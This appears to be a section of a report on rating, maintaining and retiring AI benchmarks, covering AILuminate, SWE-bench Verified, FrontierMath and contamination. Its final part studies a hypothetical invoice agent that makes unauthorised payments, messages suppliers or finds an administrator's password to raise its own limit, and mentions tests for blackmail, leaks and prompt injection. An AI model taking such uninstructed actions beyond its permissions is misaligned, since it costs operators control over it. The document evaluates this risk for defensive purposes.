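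The study is much better evidence of why developers stop than of how many do. The interviewers recruited participants through their own contacts and social media, and even in a random sample, one developer out of five would fit a true share anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. Four of the five worked in industry at the time, and their benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, so the results may not carry over to university groups or to tests of hacking. The interviewers also warn that people like to appear competent. This would lead developers to exaggerate their upkeep, which makes the four admissions more believable.

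### MLCommons and AILuminate

MLCommons grew out of a group that measured the speed of AI hardware. It has 501(c)(6) status, the US tax category for business associations. According to Ghosh and colleagues, its board balances academia, small companies and large companies. Anyone could join the working group that built AILuminate. Volunteers led eight teams within the group, and members settled design questions by consensus. Contractors made most business and infrastructure decisions. The AI Verify Foundation, another nonprofit, helped develop the benchmark and leads the work on Chinese.

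Members and sponsors fund MLCommons. Its *Our Members* page describes the consortium as "community-funded" and counts more than 125 members, and SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that several dozen technology firms back it. Some of the firms involved also make the systems that AILuminate grades. Maginative's *MLCommons Forms Working Group to Develop AI Safety Benchmarks* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the founding participants, and MLCommons chose four of these five for its first public results. The AILuminate paper lists Peter Mattson, the founder and president of MLCommons, with a Google affiliation.

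None of this shows that anyone manipulated a grade. Firms supply engineers and money that a university couldn't. MLCommons also uses a panel of scoring models, partly so that no single developer's model can favour that developer's products. A more specific concern is that sponsors could choose whether to appear in the first public results. If a sponsor could see its grade before deciding, the published list would make sponsors look better than they were, even though every grade on it was correct. A steward can prevent this by making sponsors commit to their choice before the test.

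The written rules for version 1.0 are strict. Companies that publish a grade must give the benchmark's version, and must label results from superseded versions as obsolete and unsuitable for safety decisions. They may not advertise a grade for a system whose weights, instructions or safety features differ from those tested. If a company breaks the rules, MLCommons can publicly correct it or permanently ban its system from the benchmark.

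Since the release of version 1.0 in December 2024, most of the visible activity has been expansion:

- In February 2025, version 1.1 added French, as insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reported.
- In May 2025, MLCommons (2025) announced a trial of Chinese, a partnership with the Indian industry body NASSCOM on Hindi, and grades for more models.
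- A draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, followed. MLCommons tests mainly open models with it and leaves their names out of the report, so a buyer can't yet use the results to choose a product.
- In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced a Global Assurance Program, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm.

A buyer who relies on the English grades also needs to know, for example, how many official prompts MLCommons has replaced and when it last recalculated the reference score. The paper's appendix contains a questionnaire on such matters, filled in by "Peter and Kurt", presumably Mattson and Kurt Bollacker of MLCommons. They answered yes to questions about adding new prompts to look for differences from old ones, retesting all systems periodically, and keeping a feedback channel open. They answered no to questions about searching the internet for leaked prompts and planting marked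 items that would expose a model trained on the test. Every answer is dated 30 January 2015, almost ten years before the benchmark existed. If the year should be 2025, AILuminate was eight weeks old at the time, and the yes answers about periodic work could only have been plans.

The public version record is also inconsistent. In June 2026, the MLCommons website still described the AILuminate safety benchmark as version 1.0, although version 1.1 had added French. The same page listed Chinese both as part of the benchmark and as in development. It also described all 12,000 practice prompts as public, but elsewhere MLCommons offers a small demonstration set for download and the full practice set on request. These faults are small, and AILuminate is still among the best-supported safety benchmarks, but buyers need the correct version number to compare two grades.

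### Inspect Evals, Epoch AI and a university group

MLCommons controls its prompts, scorer and harness. Most other stewards look after only part of what produces a score.

Inspect Evals, which the UK AI Security Institute and its partners support, is a collection of tests for the institute's harness. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes the tests as community-contributed and says that Epoch AI's own implementations draw on them. A correction may therefore require action from three groups. If GPQA's developers repaired a question, someone would have to update the copy in Inspect Evals, and Epoch AI would then have to adopt the change. If either update were missed, two testers could report scores on different questions under the same name.

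If a test is in Inspect Evals, somebody once made it run on government software. A rater still has to find out who maintains that test, because the institute's work on the harness doesn't fix wrong labels in contributed datasets.

Epoch AI mainly tests capabilities, and it maintains results as well as code. In February 2025 it rebuilt its system to store the prompt, the answer and the score for every question. It also promised to keep the database up to date, in many cases adding a new model on the day of its release. Epoch AI can link each result to the revision of the code that produced it, but at the time outsiders got only copies of the code, which might differ slightly. Its change log for SWE-bench Verified, which runs into 2026, shows that the work continued.

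HELM Safety is maintained by a university group, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. In November 2024, Kaiyom and colleagues at the center combined five existing safety benchmarks, including BBQ and HarmBench, and ran them on 24 models. They called the suite an "ongoing effort" to standardise safety tests. By the time they announced it, one of the six authors had left the center, and three had also co-authored AILuminate, so the people who could maintain HELM Safety had other commitments from the start. The group can keep the suite running and add new models, but if BBQ has saturated, as another Stanford database lists it, fixing that would require changing the suite's content.

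| Steward | Who does the work | Known funding | Dated evidence of work | What a rater should ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons (AILuminate) | Volunteers from member organisations; contractors | Members and sponsors, including firms whose systems it grades | Assurance program, February 2026 | How many official prompts it has replaced since 2024 |
| UK AI Security Institute and partners (Inspect Evals) | Contributors, test by test | UK government, for the harness | Differs from test to test | Who maintains this test, who pays them, and when they last changed it |
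| Epoch AI (benchmarking hub) | Its own staff | – | Revisions to SWE-bench Verified from February 2026 | Who funds it, and whether any funder's models are in the results |
| Stanford group (HELM Safety) | Researchers at the center | – | Version 1.0, November 2024 | What the group has changed since, who pays, and who takes over when authors leave |

### Public items or hidden items

A steward also has to decide who may see the benchmark's items. The two checklists conflict on this, since BetterBench gives credit for public items and BenchRisk gives credit for hidden ones.

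When a benchmark's items are public, outsiders can find wrong labels, repeat a test and see exactly where a model fails. McGregor and colleagues accept that secrecy can slow research, and recommend their precautions only for benchmarks that inform real-world decisions.

The argument for keeping test items hidden is that developers will train on any they can find, on purpose or by accident. Max Fenkell of Scale AI gives this reason in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* for withholding the data of DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with a US government testing center. Training on leaked prompts, known as contamination, may teach a chatbot to refuse those particular requests. Its safety score would then be accurate for the test but not for other requests from users.

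Keeping questions secret has drawbacks even when it works. Scale reports that models usually answer DualChem questions even after recognising that the answer could serve harmful ends, but a reader who can't see the questions can't judge whether refusing would have been sensible. MLCommons controls the results as well, and its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish unofficial ones. This prevents a company from running the practice test until it gets a good score and then advertising it. It also prevents an independent laboratory from publishing a contradictory result under the benchmark's name, so it would be hard to rate AILuminate even "Limited" for shared use on the scale proposed earlier.

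Test items also rarely stay completely secret. Testing a hosted chatbot requires sending every prompt to the developer's servers, which AILuminate's questionnaire lists as a way the benchmark could fail. A steward can also disclose the items itself, and McGregor and colleagues mention that sharing data with a paying partner would invalidate a claim of secrecy.

Several arrangements give outsiders part of what they need.

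Reviewers can use a public sample of prompts to estimate how many hidden ones are faulty. The public tenth of AILuminate's practice set contains 1,200 prompts. If they were chosen at random, the share of faulty prompts should be similar in the hidden set, which comes from the same pool. If reviewers found 60 faulty prompts, they would estimate the hidden share at 5%, plus or minus 1.2 points. For a single hazard category they would have only 100 prompts, and finding five faulty ones would be consistent with a hidden share of about 2% to 11%. However, developers can also study the sample and learn the style of the hidden prompts, and the sample tells reviewers nothing about a secret scorer.

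**Fresh items.** The steward adds new prompts and compares the results with those on old ones to check whether the old ones have leaked. Suppose a chatbot violates the standard on 2% of 12,000 old prompts and 3% of 1,000 fresh ones. The margin of error on the difference is 1.1 points, so the gap could be chance. With 3,000 fresh prompts, the margin falls to 0.7 points. The fresh prompts may also be harder, so the steward needs a control system that can't have seen the old ones. OLMo v1.0, which MLCommons included in its first results, would be suitable because its training data is public, and anyone with the prompts can check whether they are in it. If OLMo shows the same gap, the fresh prompts are probably harder. If only newer chatbots show it, leakage is more likely. This is the most informative check, but it is expensive because somebody has to write and review thousands of prompts.

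**Barriers to automatic collection.** Epoch AI lets people read its full logs after they solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps out bots. This costs almost nothing and reduces accidental leaks, but it can't stop a person from copying the questions.

**Marked items.** A benchmark developer can plant a unique string or a distinctive false item in the data and later test whether a model has learned it. A positive result is strong evidence of contamination, but a negative result is only weak evidence against it, because a company can remove the marker or train on reworded copies.

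An outside auditor, like the one suggested earlier for access records, could also inspect the hidden items and the scorer and publish the error rates. Readers would then have to trust the auditor, so the steward should pay a fee that doesn't depend on the findings.

If a benchmark is used for purchasing or regulation, it is probably worth paying for a hidden test set with a public sample, regular new items and an auditor. A university group that wants to help researchers understand refusals should publish everything and state how long it expects the scores to stay meaningful.

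### What "established steward" should require

A rater should use the phrase for a particular version of a benchmark, and only if the following were true within the past 12 months:

1. A named person had the benchmark as part of their job, with funding that lasts at least until the next review of the rating.
2. The steward published a dated change log, or a dated statement that it had checked the items and found nothing to change.
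3. Users who reported faults got an answer, and the steward revised any published scores that a correction affected.
4. Someone repeated a validity check on systems released during the year.
5. If the items are hidden, the steward reported results on fresh ones and listed everybody with access.
6. The steward named its funders and stated which of them have systems in the results.
7. A second person or body had agreed in writing to take over, and held a working copy.

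The 12-month period is a judgement based on how quickly models change. A benchmark that meets only the first three conditions still has an active steward, which four of the five developers interviewed could not offer. On the public record, AILuminate comes close to meeting the first condition. To meet the others, MLCommons would mainly have to show, with dated results, that it has followed its rules and carried out its plans, starting with the prompts it has replaced.

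The conditions don't include the institution's name because a well-known name doesn't show that anyone is maintaining the benchmark. A famous university or government institute could probably maintain one if it chose to, but the work falls to a few people whose grant or job covers it, and they can leave while the name stays on the website. Famous names also attract users whether or not anyone is doing the work, as the link between authors' reputations and citations suggests. A little-known group that keeps a dated change log and has left a copy of the hidden items with a colleague elsewhere is a safer choice than a famous one that has logged nothing since the launch announcement.

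A rater who is still unsure can spend an afternoon reading 50 of the public items, report the first real fault they find, and note how long the steward takes to reply and whether the correction appears in the change log.

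## Lowering a rating and retiring a benchmark

A steward can repair many faults in a benchmark, but some leave too little worth keeping. The rater then has to decide which ratings on the card to lower and whether people should stop using the benchmark.

### Seven grounds for withdrawal

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, propose a procedure for withdrawing, or "deprecating", benchmarks. Nobody should use a fully deprecated benchmark to evaluate current or future models, but people can keep using the sound parts of a partially deprecated one, usually in a corrected version. The table lists their seven grounds for deprecation, which they expect others to extend.

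| Ground | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores on MMLU and GSM8K are too near the ceiling to show further gains | Not specified |
| Contamination | Models have memorised leaked items | Partial: remove the leaked items or vary them at random |
| Statistical bias | Most items have the same right answer, so a model can do well by always giving it | Partial: rebalance the items |
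| Many labelling errors | About 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, as do 57% of those that reviewers analysed in virology | Partial or full, depending on how many items are affected |
| Obsolete task | BIG-Bench gives unscrambling letters the same weight as causal reasoning | Full |
| Invalid assumptions | A retrieval test asks for a single fact, while real applications combine several | Full |
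| Semantic drift | Words or labels have changed their meaning | Not specified |

Most of these examples concern capability, but the same grounds apply to safety benchmarks. For instance, a set of single questions about fraud rests on the assumption that the system can only talk, which is no longer true once the model can make payments.

San Joaquin and colleagues set no numerical thresholds, which they consider beyond the scope of their paper, and compare the grounds to case law, where precedents build up over time. Leaving thresholds out is reasonable because the same share of faulty items can invalidate one comparison and not another. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a comparison between models that score 40% and 60% will probably hold, but one between models that score 93% and 95% may not. However, they suggest that blocking access to models tested on withdrawn benchmarks could speed up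 the retirement of bad ones, and a penalty that severe needs a threshold that developers can check in advance.

The procedure has three steps. First, the steward or an outside body reviews the trend in scores, published criticism and user feedback, and decides which parts of the benchmark remain valid. Second, it publishes a report with its reasons and evidence, a timetable, any alternatives, and advice on how to interpret past results. Third, a notice should appear where the benchmark was first published, catalogues should mark the benchmark much as journals mark retracted papers, and users who rely on it for critical decisions should be notified directly.

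Outside bodies have a role because the people closest to a benchmark may not want to withdraw it. San Joaquin and colleagues note that companies have little reason to drop a test that makes their models look good, and that a benchmark's developers may want to protect their earlier work. Some developers have moved on. In one invented scenario, a university group has run out of money to maintain a test of whether models help people make controlled chemicals. A safety institute asks the group to withdraw the test and, after a set period, withdraws it itself. In another, the institute acts first because the matter is urgent. The group appeals and adds new compounds and data sources, and the institute then directs users to the improved version.

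An appeal needs at least a contact person, a timetable and the option of proposing partial instead of full withdrawal. San Joaquin and colleagues also want a board of independent experts to take part.

Their sample notice lists real faults but uses fictional dates. It partly withdraws the original version of SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, from November 2025 and recommends SWE-bench Verified as the replacement. Three months after that date, OpenAI advised developers to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

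### SWE-bench Verified from release to withdrawal

SWE-bench Verified is a capability benchmark, but it was also connected to safety decisions because OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous programming under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities.

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the original SWE-bench of 2023 had many vague task descriptions and many tests that could reject a correct fix. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers (93 in total, according to Epoch AI) review 1,699 of the tasks, with three people on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon routinely reported scores on it when they released leading models.

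The first warnings came in June 2025, when Brand and Denain examined the 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions had solved, in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* They checked 40 of these and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If the same rate held for all 85, about 30 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (6%) would be faulty. Extending the rate to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved raised the estimate to 10%, so they published a range of 5% to 10%. They had judged strictly to get an upper bound, and called the error rate relatively low.

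Brand and Denain were more worried about contamination. All the tasks came from public software projects, and Django supplied nearly half. Half the tasks dated from 2020 or earlier. They considered it safe to assume that current models had trained on the code, and probably on the fixes.

The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit of February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks, so it selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. Another team rechecked every reported fault.

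At least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) were faulty. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the description never mentioned. In one task, the test requires a function named `get_annotation`, so a programmer who solves the problem but chooses another name fails. Other tasks have tests that cover more than the description does, including one that describes a single bug but tests for three.

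With 82 faulty tasks, at least 16.4% of the full 500 are faulty, well above Brand and Denain's upper figure. The larger group of hard tasks explains part of the difference, since a fault rate of 35% among 138 tasks would make just under 10% of the full set faulty. The rest comes from a higher fault rate, perhaps because more people looked at each task.

OpenAI also tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models from different developers about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 varied its approach to draw out anything they had memorized. All three models could reproduce original fixes or exact details of the descriptions for some tasks. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed them. Separately, one test required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled the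 setting from Django's release notes and solved the task. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points contamination adds to a score.

Faulty tasks distort scores more as models improve. A model that scores 50% fails 250 tasks, so the 82 faulty ones can explain at most a third of its failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95, and the faulty tasks could explain up to 86% of those. The scores of two leading models may then differ mainly because one is better at guessing or remembering what a faulty test requires.

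A rater who used the four criteria to judge the benchmark for ranking leading models might have written the following.

| Date | Validation | Stable scoring | Use by several organisations | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Partial: three reviewers per task, but no comparison with practice | Weak: testers choose their own scaffold | None yet | Too early to grade |
| June 2025 | Partial: up to 10% of tasks faulty, high risk of contamination | Weak: one model scored 33% or 57.6% with different scaffolds | Limited | Partial: software repairs, but no new tasks |
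| February 2026 | Failed: at least 16% of tasks faulty, and models have seen some answers | Better within Epoch AI's new version, still weak between testers | Limited | Weak: OpenAI has stopped using it and names no successor in charge |

Although the benchmark was an industry standard, its rating for shared use never rises above "Limited" because independent testers didn't reach matching scores. In the table, Epoch AI measured 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528, while the model's own developer measured 57.6%.

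By June 2025, a rater had enough evidence to put validation under review. A fuller audit was possible soon afterwards, since o3 was already public that summer. But an audit like OpenAI's, which examined only tasks that were hard for a model, would still have missed tests that accept bad fixes. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the study of maintainers' decisions described earlier, documents that problem.

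### The replacement failed too

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified until better evaluations were ready. It called SWE-bench Pro "not perfect" but had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in it. OpenAI had not yet audited the new benchmark's tasks as it had those in SWE-bench Verified. These tasks also came from the history of software projects, so people had again written the tests to check a particular change, not to grade other solutions.

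In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were counted as broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Neither count includes faults among the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

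The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken ones. Passing those tasks is weak evidence of skill, because some had tests that were too lenient, and on others the model must have guessed or remembered a requirement that the description left out.

In February 2026, a rating card for SWE-bench Pro would have had a favorable note about contamination and nothing under "labels". Given that gap, a rater should not have called the benchmark validated, however urgent the need for a successor. Raters must judge a replacement on its own evidence, especially if its developers built it in much the same way as the benchmark that failed.

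### What a warning label should contain

By September 2026, Epoch AI had put the label "Flawed" on its page for SWE-bench Verified. The page's change log has no entry for the label, and the FAQ for Epoch AI's benchmarking hub doesn't define it or list other grades. The page still mentions the old error estimate of 5% to 10%. Readers can't tell whether the label refers to the tests, to contamination or to both.

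Vals AI, another company that tests models, uses a more informative label. Its notice on *GPQA Diamond* reads "Archived Benchmark" and gives saturation as the reason. According to the notice, Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models but keeps the old results for the record. Saturation differs from SWE-bench Verified's problem, since a saturated benchmark may have been sound when older models were tested on it.

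A benchmark's label should also appear wherever people combine its scores with others. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* still lists SWE-bench Verified as an input to the organisation's index of general capability. There may be good reason to keep it, since old benchmarks help to compare models from different years and it is only one of 59 in the index, but someone who reads only the index won't see the warning.

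A label should at least name the affected version, the fault, the date, and the uses for which the score is no longer reliable.

### FrontierMath as a case of repair

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems in four tiers of difficulty, also measures capability. Epoch AI maintains it. OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it.

The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faults that Epoch AI handled in January 2026. One was in the scorer, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers. The other was in the wording of a problem, which made the stored answers to it unusable, so Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. It adjusted the scores and changed the version number to 1.1.4.

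Epoch AI reported much larger flaws on 11 May. In a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, it said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that it believed most of the flags were right. It would release a corrected version after people had checked the flags. The notice let users stop relying on the scores a month before that version was ready.

Epoch AI released version 2 of FrontierMath on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that the update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The earlier estimate of the error rate was 7% to 10%, according to Value The Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*. The old version remains online under the label "v1, old".

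FrontierMath had a much higher known share of faulty items than SWE-bench Verified, but it was easier to keep in use. A single organisation controlled the items, the scorer and many of the stored answers, and most of the problems had never been public. Correcting a faulty test in SWE-bench Verified would not undo models' exposure to the published fix. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest withdrawing just the contaminated items, but that works only if enough items remain, and every task in SWE-bench Verified came from public code.

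In both cases, the first estimate of the error rate was far too low. A rater should therefore treat a first estimate as provisional, especially if it comes from a small sample or the reviewers found the items hard to judge.

### When a test reaches the end of its range

A benchmark can also stop being useful for the strongest systems even if none of its items are faulty. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

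This limit doesn't affect a two-hour result for an older model. For a new model, a result near the limit suggests that the horizon is long but doesn't measure it precisely. If two successive models reach the limit, we can't conclude that progress has stopped. The rater should lower the grade for measuring the strongest models and keep the grade for measuring weaker ones.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level observed in practice. A rater can check both conditions, and GPQA Diamond meets them. On Vals AI's table of 1 September 2026, the top three models score 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. The test has 198 questions, so the gap between first and third place is about one and a half questions.

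A benchmark's practical ceiling may be well below 100%. If a model without inside knowledge can't pass the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the highest score it can reach is about 84%, and the 80.9% score from early 2026 was already close to that.

Safety benchmarks usually reach the limit of what they can measure when chatbots score zero violations. A chatbot with no violations in 1,000 independent prompts could still have a true violation rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful answers in a million similar requests. A benchmark at this limit can no longer rank the safest chatbots, but it can still show that an update has broken a safeguard.

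### Expiry dates

A rating should lapse on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Twelve months is a reasonable maximum, which matches the conditions for an established steward. SWE-bench Verified would then have needed a new check in August 2025, about six months before OpenAI published its audit. Renewal is also getting easier. Epoch AI and OpenAI both used AI systems to flag suspicious items for people to review, and OpenAI notes that flaws have recently become easier to detect.

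Public items need a second limit that depends on the model. If a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, is later than the publication of the answers, the answers may be in that data. For a benchmark of mathematical problems that were unsolved when it started, Epoch AI compares models' published cutoffs with the dates of the first solutions. For a safety benchmark with public prompts, the rating could hold automatically for models whose cutoff is before the prompts were published, and for other models only after a check for contamination.

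The card should distinguish a lapsed grade from a failed one. "Lapsed" means nobody has checked the grade recently, and a buyer may decide to pay for a check.

### Events that should trigger a review

Some events call for a review before the expiry date. The numbers below are judgements, not established standards.

| Event | Immediate change to the card | What restores the grade |
|---|---|---|
| The best systems fail fewer than twice as many items as the estimated number of faulty ones | Validation "under review" for ranking those systems | An audit of the items they fail, and of a random sample of those they pass |
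| A system passes items that reviewers consider nearly impossible, or recalls hidden details | Validation "under review" for that system and newer ones | Similar results on fresh items of equal difficulty |
| The best score rises by more than 30 points in six months | A note beside the score | A check for leaks and lenient scoring |
| The best systems are within the margin of error and near the ceiling | Not valid for ranking the best systems | Harder items |
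| A website, tool or law that the items depend on changes | Affected items suspended | A successful run with a known correct solution |
| The steward loses its staff or funding | Maintenance lowered | A successor with a working copy |

The first trigger follows from the problem with SWE-bench Verified. Once the best system has fewer than twice as many failures as there are faulty items, faults could account for more than half of its failures. If an estimated 10% of items are faulty, this happens when the system scores above 80%, which the best models had done by February 2026. On a safety benchmark, the rater would compare the number of recorded violations with the number of false alarms from the scorer.

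This trigger wouldn't have caught the errors in FrontierMath, because Gemini 3 Pro still failed 62% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 of the old version, far more than twice the estimated 10%. Benchmarks also need regular audits of a random sample. If competent reviewers find no faults in 100 random items, the true share of faulty items is probably below 3%. The reviewers' competence matters a great deal, since Epoch AI's earlier estimate suggests its first checks missed many errors.

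Tests that use live websites need more frequent attention. OSWorld, for example, tests agents that operate computers. XLANG, the group behind it, found that sites had changed their page structure, blocked automated visitors or added CAPTCHAs. An agent may then fail a task it could have completed the month before, and if the task is harmful, that failure would make the agent look safer.

A review also needs a deadline. Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath 32 days after its public warning, so 90 days seems generous for most benchmarks. If the steward hasn't answered by then, the grade should fall.

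The "under review" mark should stay in place during an appeal, because a week's delay usually harms a buyer less than approving an unsafe system. But this could let a company suspend any benchmark on which its product does badly just by complaining. To prevent this, the rater should accept only complaints that identify specific items or include results that others can check, and should publish who made them.

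### How to read old scores after a downgrade

Without stored results for each item, a tester can't correct a score for faulty items. Suppose a model passed 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a score of 80%. If it failed all 82 faulty tasks, it passed 400 of the other 418, or 96%. If it passed 40 of the faulty tasks, it passed 360 of the others, or 86%. Two models with the same original score could therefore differ by about ten points after correction. Stanford University (2025) reports that flawed items can promote weaker models and penalise better ones.

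Contamination is harder to correct. Results remain usable for models that can't have seen the items, but the size of the error is unknown for later models. The original SWE-bench Verified scores aren't a reliable upper or lower limit on skill, because memorised answers and lenient tests raise them while overly strict tests lower them.

Scores on the old and new versions of FrontierMath are comparable only after the kind of rerun already described for new items.

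The rater should also ask which past decisions relied on the score, starting with approvals. If a company released a chatbot because none of its answers to 1,000 prompts were marked harmful, and the scorer later turns out to miss a fifth of violations, the company should have the stored answers marked again. A decision to stop a release can stand after the downgrade if a person has read the recorded answers and confirmed that the chatbot gave working instructions for a bomb.

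## Choosing which benchmark to rely on first

A developer with a release decision to make may have a dozen benchmarks at hand, all with current ratings, and their results may conflict. Someone has to settle beforehand which result counts most. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Name the decision and the risk.
2. Discard every test that doesn't measure that risk.
3. Apply a minimum on each criterion to the tests that remain.
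4. Choose the primary probe, then the evidence that will support it.

What a test has to do well depends on the decision it will inform. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a division of evaluations by purpose. Engineers look for errors during development, buyers select a model for a use, operators and regulators judge whether a system is ready for deployment, and researchers study what a model can do in general. An engineer can use a test that exaggerates the failure rate, as long as the measured rate falls when the model improves, but a regulator who allows at most one failure in 10,000 needs the rate itself to be accurate. The written decision should therefore include the score that would change it.

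Evaluators can decide which benchmarks to discard using a distinction from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A benchmark may measure the construct directly, predict the outcome of interest, or be only conceptually related to it. If it is only conceptually related, evaluators need separate evidence for the link, for example from threat models, which describe who could cause a harm and how. Without that evidence, they should discard the benchmark regardless of its maturity rating.

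The minimums are separate so that good maintenance can't hide poor validation. They should also be higher for approving a release than for stopping one, as in the example of the bank's 60-question spreadsheet.

Among the tests that pass, the primary probe should be the one with the strongest validation for this use, even if another has a better total rating. The developer has to choose it before seeing any results, since otherwise they could pick the test with the most favorable result. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the "benchmark lottery" hypothesis that small changes in the choice of tasks can substantially change how methods rank.

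Supporting evidence is most useful if it has different weaknesses from the primary probe. Red-teaming or logs from a trial would support a benchmark scored by a language model better than another benchmark with the same scorer would. Supporting evidence also gives the developer something to fall back on if the primary probe loses its rating, as SWE-bench Verified did. A confirmed violation in the supporting evidence should outweigh a clean score on the primary probe.

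### Why relevance comes before maturity

A test result is evidence only if safe and unsafe systems tend to get different results. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{safe})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{unsafe})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. In an invented example, a developer thinks its agent has a 50% chance of being safe in the relevant sense. On a mature benchmark for an unrelated risk, 95% of safe agents pass and so do 95% of unsafe ones. The ratio is 1, so the developer's estimate should still be 50% after a pass. More prompts, more users or a better steward wouldn't change the ratio.

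On a crude test of the right risk, 90% of safe agents and 45% of unsafe ones pass. A pass then raises the probability that an agent is safe from 50% to 67%, and a failure lowers it to 15%. If the scorer is later improved so that only 10% of unsafe agents pass, a pass raises the probability to 90%. Maturity therefore makes a relevant test much more informative, but it can't make an irrelevant test informative.

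An irrelevant test with a high rating can even do harm, because its narrow margins of error and famous users make the result persuasive.

Putting relevance first can go wrong because anyone can give a new test a relevant name. An evaluator who screens tests by title will keep some bad ones, so this step requires reading a sample of items and the scoring rule. Even then, relevance is only plausible until validation studies confirm it, so the minimums still apply afterwards.

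### An agent that might exceed its authority

A hypothetical developer wants to sell an agent that handles invoices without supervision. The agent may match invoices to orders and pay up to $500, but it needs a manager's approval for larger payments and may not write to suppliers. The developer has to judge whether the agent will stay within these limits.

In October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an official definition of the risk in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The agencies now use the term "super intelligence" (SI) for advanced AI. They define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's means of oversight or its explicit or implicit limits on the task. "Uninstructed" means that neither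 the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies therefore count actions caused by a prompt injection as instructed actions. The agencies' examples of control incidents outside hacking include unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders, which are the invoice agent's developer's concerns.

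The developer has two benchmarks, both invented for this example. One is a mature set of 5,000 harmful chat prompts. The other is a new, little-used set of 200 simulated office tasks. Each task comes with written permissions and an easier way to complete it that would violate them.

| | Harmful chat prompts | New agent test | Minimum for unsupervised release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk measured | Harmful compliance | Uninstructed actions outside the permitted scope | Uninstructed actions |
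| Validation | Good, for chat | Auditors have compared the tasks with the definition, but nobody has compared the scorer with people | Validated for this risk |
| Stable scoring | Good | Settings published, but not the scorer's error rates | Known error rates and spread between runs |
| Shared use | Strong | None | Limited |
| Maintenance | Established steward | The lead author, with funding until the next review | A funded steward until the next review |

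The chat prompts don't fit the developer's definition, because each one instructs the system to do something harmful and the definition excludes instructed actions. AgentHarm's scores were only weakly related to those on the test of blackmail and leaks described earlier, so a model trained to refuse crimes may not respect limits in general. The developer should keep the chat score for the separate question of whether people can talk the agent into helping with fraud.

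The agent test measures the right risk but meets only one of the four minimums, so the developer has no primary probe for approving the release. The developer can still use the test as its primary probe for stopping the release, provided two people read each flagged transcript and confirm that the agent broke a written permission without being told to.

Suppose the developer runs every task five times, as researchers at Princeton University did in the study behind their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), and reviewers confirm violations on six tasks. On two of them the agent breaks its limits in all five runs, and on the other four it does so once. The *Comment* points out that developers can target failures on a fixed set of tasks but not failures that shift unpredictably. The developer can therefore try to fix the two consistent failures, but the other four are a reason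 to doubt that a fix would be complete.

The Princeton researchers also want benchmarks to record how severe each violation is. Paying $520 without approval is much less severe than finding an administrator's password and raising the limit. In their study, a language model checked the records of customer-service agents against written constraints, quoted the evidence and rated the severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model tested.

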